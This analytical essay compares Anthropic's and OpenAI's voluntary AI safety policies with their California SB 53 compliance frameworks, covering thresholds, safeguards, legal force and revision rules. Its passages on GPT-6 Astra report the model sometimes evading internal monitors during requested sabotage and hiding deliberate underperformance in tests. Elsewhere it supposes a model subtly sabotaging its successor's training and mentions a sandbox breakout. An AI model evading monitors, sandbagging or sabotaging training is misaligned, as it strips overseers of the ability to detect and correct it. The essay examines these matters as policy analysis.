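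Each report describes the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about its models and the safeguards in place. It assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards described in a report or track and report noteworthy departures, usually in a later report.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already create. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect board members.

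When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it assessed its models' alignment risk as "very low". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next models' system card, notes that the rating rose to "low" following the August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations.

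### Two meanings of "catastrophic risk"

The two documents use "catastrophic risk" differently, so they can't share a single measure of risk. In the first footnote of the RSP, Anthropic says it uses the term in its "plain meaning", for harms on the scale of existential threats or global destabilisation. Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws that set specific thresholds, such as SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks.

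Suppose an AI system, acting without human supervision, attacks a shipping company's computers and causes $2 billion in property damage. That is twice SB 53's damage threshold, so a foreseeable and material risk of such an attack would be a catastrophic risk under the act. The attack wouldn't threaten humanity's survival and probably wouldn't destabilise global systems, so it might not count as catastrophic in the RSP.

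Suppose a model that Anthropic uses internally subtly alters the training of its successor, making the successor harder to control. Nobody is hurt at the time. The RSP covers this directly, because such sabotage could substantially raise the odds of a later catastrophe. SB 53 might cover it too, but someone would first have to show a foreseeable and material risk that the sabotage would contribute to a single incident above the act's thresholds for casualties or damage.

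Anthropic may therefore conclude in a Risk Report that catastrophic risk is low without concluding that the risk of an incident with 51 casualties is low.

The footnote is a sensible drafting choice. Anthropic wrote the RSP for extreme risks, and adopting California's numbers would have greatly lowered its threshold. The RSP's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. The footnote also helps Anthropic legally by making it harder to argue that the company wrote the RSP to manage the risks that SB 53 defines.

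### Which document is narrower

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | For SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No number; the most severe harms, such as existential threats |
| Risk categories | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D |
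| Safeguards | Anthropic's approach to mitigation, protection of model weights and incident response | Existing protections or better for chemical and biological weapons, plus Roadmap goals and industry recommendations |
| Internal use | SB 53 requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use | Risk Reports cover the most significant internal models; analysis of a new one due within 30 days in some cases |
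| Outside review | SB 53 requires a description of how Anthropic uses third parties | Outside review of some Risk Reports; a third-party check of procedures about once a year |
| Legal status | SB 53 requires Anthropic to comply with its frontier AI framework | Voluntary |

The FCF is broader on the first two rows. It has categories for cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and manipulation, which have no rows in the RSP's table. Its threshold for harm under SB 53 is also far lower. Anthropic says in the RSP that it deliberately kept the policy focused on the central measures for the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face".

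Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it also studies subjects outside the RSP's shorter list of risks, including cybersecurity, child safety and election integrity. But the RSP's requirements for publishing analyses and justifying decisions focus on the risks in its table, so Anthropic makes fewer specific promises about its other work.

The safeguards are harder to rank. The RSP's table names specific protections against chemical and biological weapons, such as classifiers. For misaligned AI, Anthropic mainly plans to report on capabilities and monitoring. The Attorney General could enforce a firm promise in the FCF to apply one safeguard, so that promise could be worth more than several ambitious goals in the RSP. But a specific promise in the RSP that employees and outside reviewers can check could be worth more than a vague description in the FCF.

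The RSP covers internal use in more detail than SB 53 requires. If Anthropic determines that a model used internally could pose misalignment or automated R&D risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic makes that determination itself and has no deadline for doing so. SB 53 does not require this kind of public report.

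The RSP also goes beyond SB 53 on outside review. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there. They receive the report with almost no redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning, any disagreements they have and whether it redacted too much.

However, Anthropic only has to obtain this review if a report covers a highly capable model and redactions prevent an outside researcher from judging its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic may keep a review requested by the Trust private. A report on less capable models may therefore have no outside reviewer. The third-party check happens every year, but it covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

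Zhu found that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the RSP to a compliance document when it wrote version 3.0. Such commitments may carry more legal weight there than in the RSP. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and commitments to third-party audits.

Calling the FCF narrower than the RSP is therefore wrong about subject matter but more accurate about process. In the RSP, Anthropic promises three things that SB 53 does not require: to weigh its models' benefits against their risks in public, to give at least 200 employees an unredacted risk assessment, and to have outsiders check its procedures each year.

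### Cyber offence from one document to the other

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) recorded that Anthropic assessed its models' cyber capabilities but had no formal threshold for them at any level of the RSP. The FCF introduced cyber tiers in December 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which compares several companies' criteria, reports that the tiers took account of novelty, persistence and the extent of automation. By these criteria, a model that found unknown flaws and attacked a network for days without help would be more worrying than one that explained a known attack to a human hacker.

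In March 2026, Anthropic revised the tiers for cyber offence and the other categories to reflect its changing view of the threats and of its models' capabilities. It did not add cyber offence to the RSP's table. According to Zhu, it had removed a commitment in February to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Such a list would have suited a serious risk that had no threshold.

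The gap mattered almost immediately. In April 2026 Anthropic completed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The company gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. It also extended access to more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to *Section 1* of an online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic restricted access because of the model's cyber capabilities, not because the RSP required it. According to *Section 3*, classifiers monitored how the partners used the model as a second safeguard.

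Anthropic imposed this significant restriction on a commercial product although its voluntary policy, the RSP, had no cyber threshold. That is some evidence that the company takes risks seriously even when the RSP doesn't require it to, and a reason not to treat the RSP as a full account of how Anthropic decides what to release.

In June Anthropic split its next model into two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block requests for help with harmful activities, including ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evasion of security software and data theft.

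In the system card for the two models, Anthropic wrote that it had tested their risks "as outlined in our RSP and Frontier Compliance Framework", but it put this statement under the heading of RSP evaluations. A reader could easily assume that every result in that section concerned the voluntary policy.

The later card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, also links to both documents. In it, Anthropic reported that these models had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including one that used the Firefox browser. Anthropic also reported that it had widened the safety margin of its classifiers so that they would block more borderline requests.

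The legal force of each statement depends on which document it appears in. If Anthropic wrote in the FCF that it would keep a certain classifier running on every public model in a given cyber tier, SB 53 would require it to do so for the models and risks that the act covers. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that developers would have to be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

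SB 53 might not cover a promise about cyber risks, for two reasons. The act's cyberattack category concerns a model acting without meaningful human oversight, so it may not include a criminal directing Claude through an attack step by step. The EU Code's category of offensive cyber capabilities has no such condition. The California duty also applies only to models above the act's threshold for computing power, however well they score on hacking tests. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed this threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI.

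The RSP contains no cyber threshold and no cyber safeguard that Anthropic must apply when a threshold is crossed. If a Risk Report described the classifier, the RSP would require Anthropic to keep using it or to track and report any noteworthy change, but SB 53 sets no penalty for breaking that voluntary promise.

In the system card, Anthropic describes the model at release and does not commit to keeping its safeguards in place. If Anthropic wrote that a classifier protects Fable 5.1 and switched it off a month later, it would break the law only if the FCF or another legal duty required the classifier to stay on. But if the classifier had never been running, the description would have been false, and Anthropic could face a claim under SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

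## How OpenAI divides its commitments

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Like Anthropic, it kept its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework (PF). OpenAI's two documents are more alike than Anthropic's, because OpenAI took several of the FGF's capability thresholds almost word for word from the PF. But it left out most of the PF's rules on what must happen once a model crosses a threshold.

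### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote the FGF for both SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, so it covers frontier models as California defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk as the EU AI Act defines them. The default European computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so the FGF can apply to some models that SB 53 does not cover.

OpenAI lists four categories of risk:

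- cyber offence, such as making large attacks easier for people with little skill;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
- harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference;
- loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Three of the categories have a scale with three tiers. In shortened form, they are:

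| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help that public sources also offer, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
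| CBRN | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evades detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and may escape human control unnoticed |
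| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

The CBRN scale has no nuclear or radiological threshold, despite its name. OpenAI explains that the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

OpenAI thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable for an influence operation, which depends on how many accounts someone runs and what they post. But it leaves the public unable to tell when OpenAI would consider a model too manipulative to release. The Code requires signatories to set risk tiers and consider manipulation, so the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

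### How OpenAI accepts a risk

OpenAI bases its decision to release a model on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Before deployment, it runs tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attacks by expert testers, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

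OpenAI next weighs the scale and probability of harm against the safeguards and adds a safety margin. It treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development, internal use and release. Otherwise, it does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce the risk sufficiently.

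OpenAI also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable developments could undermine that conclusion. This record is useful because staff and regulators can check it later. But the FGF contains no figure for an acceptable probability of harm and no list of the safeguards each tier requires, so two companies could follow the same procedure with the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

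OpenAI splits legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes", but the FGF does not specify whether they can stop a release that the American company has approved.

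### The Preparedness Framework beside it

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be current. OpenAI's 1 September 2026 announcement, *Path to Astra*, linked to the page that introduced that version.

The PF deals with much larger disasters than the FGF. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The FGF covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. A cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients would exceed the FGF's fatality figure but fall far short of the PF's.

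SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the statutory threshold but not the FGF's figure for fatalities. The difference may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI gives its figures as examples of severe harm and states elsewhere in the document that the FGF covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. A court could therefore interpret the FGF to include serious injuries, though OpenAI could have avoided the question by copying the statute's wording.

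OpenAI lowered its harm threshold without lowering its capability thresholds. Tier 3 for cyber offence closely matches the "Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework (PF), and tiers 2 and 3 for CBRN closely match the PF's "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI had designed those PF thresholds around harm to thousands of people. A model in cyber tier 1 may materially help an active attack on several organisations, which could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage. The tiers wouldn't distinguish that model from one that only repeats public information.

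The PF and the FGF also categorize risks differently. The PF has three "Tracked Categories", for which OpenAI tests every model the policy covers: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five "Research Categories" cover risks that OpenAI considers less developed or harder to measure: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. In the FGF, OpenAI puts several of these under loss of control.

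The PF sets precise thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it enables OpenAI to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The FGF has no comparable measure of research speed.

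Harmful manipulation is the only category unique to the FGF. The first version of the PF included persuasion and set its "Critical" threshold at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, arguing that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It continued to restrict political campaigning with its products and to investigate influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing, though he agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society. OpenAI restored the subject in the FGF, as European rules require, but did not set a threshold for it.

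The PF applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model. OpenAI can also apply it to systems that only its staff use, if those systems represent a substantial increase in capability. The PF can therefore cover a wider range of models than the FGF, which covers a wider range of harms.

The policies differ most in what they require after a high rating. At "High", the PF requires specified security controls. For biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, it also requires safeguards against misuse to be in place before release. At "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The FGF does not tie particular safeguards to any tier.

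### Firm, hedged and exploratory wording

SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with the FGF, so the strength of each duty depends on how OpenAI worded it. These examples are shortened:

| What OpenAI wrote in the FGF | Strength | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Models undergo a set of tests before deployment | Firm | Releasing a covered model without the tests |
| OpenAI documents why a model's risks are acceptable | Firm | Approving a model without that document |
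| OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models | Firm | Letting six months pass without a decision |
| Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit | Firm | Storing or sending weights unencrypted |
| OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Hedged | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Hedged | Leaving out tiers where they were plainly appropriate |
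| OpenAI may run lighter tests "from time to time" | Hedged | Almost nothing |
| The approach to manipulation "remains exploratory" | Exploratory | Almost nothing |
| Loss-of-control tiers, apart from self-improvement, may "evolve substantially" | Exploratory | Ignoring the tiers while they are in force, perhaps |
| OpenAI will continue to research nuclear and radiological threats | Exploratory | Stopping the research altogether |

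OpenAI's firm duties are mostly procedural. It must run tests, record its reasons and review its reports on schedule, and an investigator could check all of this against company records. OpenAI has much more discretion over safeguards, because it promises only "appropriate" ones and the required tests need not lead to any particular protection.

The ban on deploying a model with unacceptable risk is firmly worded, but OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would ideally have a record showing that OpenAI judged the risk too high and released the model anyway, but a company is unlikely to produce one. It would be easier to prove that OpenAI had no written justification for the release, or that it ignored its own test results when writing one.

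The sentence about outside experts is about as weak as the invented example "we may consult outside experts". OpenAI lists some options, including independent evaluators and stress tests of safeguards, but doesn't commit to using any of them for any model. The Preparedness Framework is only slightly firmer. In it, OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible".

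The sentence in the FGF most relevant to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outward connections. OpenAI's models were in a sandbox, as promised, but OpenAI hadn't promised that they would be unable to break out of it.

OpenAI also wrote in the FGF that its environments are "continuously monitored". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring of model behaviour had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. The FGF sentence comes from a passage on security and could refer only to ordinary monitoring of computers and networks. The Attorney General could argue that it also covers model behaviour, in which case the two statements would conflict. On the public evidence,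 a claim that OpenAI broke the FGF through the attack would be weak.

### GPT-6 Astra at the highest level

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" under the PF. On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for cybersecurity, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest.

By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold and released it two days later.

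OpenAI did not mention the FGF in any of its four main announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. It discussed the rating, the safeguards and the decision to release entirely in terms of the PF. But Astra's abilities as OpenAI described them also fit tier 3 of the FGF, since the two thresholds have nearly the same wording. The requirements differ:

| Stage | PF at "Critical" | FGF at cyber tier 3 |
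|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No release if residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures reduce it enough |
| Internal use | Safeguards are necessary whether or not OpenAI plans a release | OpenAI may approve internal use if residual risk is acceptable; the FGF covers internal models only "in some cases" |
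| Further development | OpenAI must halt until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical" standard | OpenAI may approve continued development if residual risk is acceptable; there is no explicit duty to halt |

The two documents set nearly the same test for releasing a model, and OpenAI's preparations for releasing Astra would count towards both. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In one set of tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. If it had released Astra with no new safeguards, the Attorney General could have used OpenAI's statements about the danger as evidence that the residual risk was unacceptable.

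The FGF is much weaker on internal use. OpenAI applies it to internal models only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight, whereas SB 53 treats those risks as just one example of catastrophic risk from internal use. If an employee used Astra to attack a power company, the model would be following instructions and might not be circumventing any oversight, so the FGF might not apply. The PF covers this case more clearly, because it calls for protection against malicious insiders as well as misaligned models at the "Critical" level.

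OpenAI put strong internal controls in place. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), new versions of the model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them as coding agents, and monitors could alert people with the power to stop a task. OpenAI said in August that if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, it expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Neither framework contains the 30-minute rule, so OpenAI could relax it without departing from the text of either.

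The duty to halt development is the hardest part of the PF to assess. The PF's appendix describes safeguards for the "High" level but none for "Critical". OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the PF before any model became "Critical". It seems not to have updated it before releasing Astra, although it announced in August that it "will evolve" the policy.

It is unclear whether OpenAI complied. It held back a large training run until 28 August and paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. But it described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face attack, and it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the specified safeguards, so it didn't need to halt completely. It could also argue that the duty began only when it confirmed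 the rating on 1 September. The second argument is weaker, because OpenAI usually treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out.

The first argument is plausible, since the PF does not prescribe where or in how much detail OpenAI must specify the standard. OpenAI also accepted real delays and costs. However, a company that waits to write a standard until it needs one can always choose one it can meet.

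The legal consequences would have been slight either way. If OpenAI had ignored the PF in August and continued all of Astra's training without new controls, it would have broken its voluntary policy but probably not the FGF's rule on residual risk, which explicitly forbids only deployment.

Astra is also hard to place on the FGF's scale for loss of control. Tier 2 includes a model that can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. It could also hide deliberate underperformance in tests. Whether Astra belongs in tier 2 depends partly on how often a model must evade detection to count as doing so "reliably". OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than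 GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall, so its ability to evade monitoring did not mean that it tended to do so. Moving Astra into tier 2 would not automatically require any new safeguard under the FGF.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first five months

OpenAI has named the FGF as its SB 53 framework since 28 May 2026. It is not publicly clear which document had that role between 1 January and that date. OpenAI did not identify one in its replies about GPT-5.3-Codex or when it announced the FGF. This matters because the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53 in February depends on a promise in the PF.

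OpenAI's framework for SB 53 was most likely its Preparedness Framework (PF). The PF was OpenAI's established public safety framework, and it addressed most of the ten topics that SB 53 lists, including capability thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and the security of model weights. In the dispute, OpenAI argued about what the PF meant. If it had a separate framework for the law, it could simply have answered that the PF was voluntary.

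This evidence is inconclusive because the PF fitted SB 53 imperfectly. Its threshold for severe harm was far above California's, and it had little on identifying and reporting critical safety incidents. If OpenAI had published another framework for SB 53, the disputed promise may have been voluntary. If it had published no framework for SB 53, it would have violated the act in a different way.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds in all three of the company's main cyber tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached "High" but applied the rating as a precaution.

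For a model with that rating, the PF lists safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The list contains no condition about autonomy. A neighbouring column describes the risk that a model could undermine OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI treated this phrase as a condition for the safeguards and promised to clarify the wording in a later version.

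The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The safeguard is listed in the column of requirements without qualification. The PF also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which proposes a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has that ability and a "High" rating. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement in the cybersecurity entry would add little to the autonomy entry. Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the wording unambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said much the same on X.

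But OpenAI can also meet the Preparedness Framework's misalignment requirement by showing that a model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. Both readings therefore depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that it couldn't, while under OpenAI's own reading, safeguards were necessary only if there was reason to think it could.

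That difference mattered because the evidence was thin. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that the substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts showed no such ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested GPT-5.3-Codex and saw it continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

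OpenAI had checked its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. The company would therefore have had a hard time showing that it complied if the PF was its framework under SB 53, the requirement applied without a condition, and the act covered GPT-5.3-Codex. Whether the act covers the model depends on the computing power used to train it.

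California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose and change its own safety plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned the same safeguard again in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. By then OpenAI's framework under SB 53 was the FGF, which does not require misalignment safeguards at a "High" cyber rating or at the matching tier 2. The promise disputed in February remained in the PF, which OpenAI now presents as its own approach beyond what the law requires.

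## How each document can be changed

Anthropic and OpenAI can each change both their compliance framework and their voluntary safety policy without permission from any public authority. SB 53 sets a deadline for announcing changes to a compliance framework. Each company sets its own procedure for changing its voluntary policy, and can change that procedure too. Anthropic made the most contested revision so far on 24 February 2026, when it dropped the implied commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), two months after publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF).

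### The 30-day rule

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. After a material modification, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't have to get approval or give notice beforehand. The act sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could probably comply by writing that a safeguard had become too expensive.

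Because the 30 days start with the modification, a company may act on a change before the public hears of it. Suppose a company drops a safeguard from its framework on 1 June, releases a model without it on 5 June, and publishes the new text on 1 July. It has met the deadline, but its published framework still required the safeguard when it released the model, and the text of the act doesn't settle whether it met its duty to comply. The Attorney General could argue that an unpublished change doesn't excuse a company from following the published version. The company could reply that the 30 days would be pointless if a change had no effect until publication.

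### What "material" leaves open

SB 53 does not define a material modification. The company first decides whether a change is material, and the Attorney General could challenge that decision. One plausible test is whether the change affects what the company has to do about catastrophic risk. Reordering the whole document might not meet that test, but replacing "will" with "may" in a single sentence could.

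Edits to definitions are harder to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the RSP's threshold for automated R&D, which helps determine when an outsider must review a Risk Report. On its policy page, Anthropic called this a minor update that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it wrote that the update involved "some substantive changes". The label had no legal effect because the RSP is voluntary. But in July Anthropic edited the matching tier of the FCF, and for that document the label determines whether the company must publish a justification.

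Several small edits can also add up to a large one, and SB 53 has no rule for when a company must treat them as one change.

The company must publish both the new text and the justification "clearly and conspicuously". An episode from March 2025 suggests why that matters. Anthropic dropped a promise from the original RSP to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On its policy page, it described the new version as containing minor updates and did not mention the dropped promise. It did mention it in the changelog, where it gave the reason that capability thresholds don't naturally come grouped in levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published when Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus two months later, accused the company of possibly abandoning one of its earliest promises. Obsolete later added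 that the change was discussed in a redline, a marked-up comparison of two versions, linked from the page. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but readers had to open a second document to learn of it, which might not be conspicuous enough for a compliance framework.

### Who has to agree

| Document | Who decides on a change | When the public sees it | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCF (Anthropic) | SB 53 requires no approval, and Anthropic's announcement named no approver | Within 30 days if material, under SB 53 | At least yearly, under SB 53 |
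| FGF (OpenAI) | The legal department oversees the process; two boards see material updates | Within 30 days if material, with a changelog | At least every 12 months |
| RSP (Anthropic) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves | On or before the day the change takes effect, with a changelog | No fixed interval |
| PF (OpenAI) | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | No fixed deadline | At least yearly |

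The people who may propose an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) include the general counsel and the heads of security and compliance. The legal department decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI then presents material updates "for oversight" to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company. It doesn't commit to getting either body's approval for an update, or even to showing them the update before it takes effect.

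SB 53 doesn't mention boards, but OpenAI's FGF requires it to present updates to them. Because the law requires OpenAI to comply with the FGF, it would violate both if it made a material change and never told the boards.

OpenAI's first yearly assessment of the FGF is due by 1 January 2027, because the company counts from the day SB 53 took effect. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code, but it makes no such promise for California.

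Less is public about how the FCF is changed. When Anthropic announced the framework, it did not explain who would approve changes. SB 53 requires the document to cover how the company revisits and updates it. The law requires only a yearly review, but Anthropic issued four versions in the seven months to July 2026 and keeps a changelog.

Anthropic's rules for changing the RSP, its voluntary policy, are stricter than those the law requires for a compliance framework, but no outsider can enforce them. The board must approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must also publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so there is no month in which the company may follow an unpublished text.

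The Safety Advisory Group, a body inside OpenAI, reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework (PF) and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI promised to review the PF at least once a year. Version 2 had not been replaced by April 2026, a year after its release, which is consistent with a review that found no need for a new version.

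OpenAI can also relax the PF's requirements without revising the document. When it introduced version 2, it reserved the right to adjust them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check before making any adjustment that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

### The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. *Version 3.0* (2026) left that language out.

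The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's promises about the future. The old policy required Anthropic, at higher capability levels, to reach roughly RAND's fourth level of security, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Version 3.0 instead made this a recommendation for the whole industry. According to GovAI, the old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, while the new one specifies them only for the next level. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

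One of the deleted thresholds covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" for any such model, explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but conceded that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

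#### Anthropic's reasons

Besides the concern that rivals might not pause, Anthropic gave reasons from its two and a half years of using the policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

Some of the higher requirements also looked impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that its fifth security level, meant to protect against the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had never fully defined its own higher safety levels, so it could have defined them to make compliance easy, but it said this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

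GovAI argues that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The Opus 4.6 determination was a close call, so this incentive could have mattered there, although there is no evidence that it influenced Anthropic's judgement.

#### The critics and the replies

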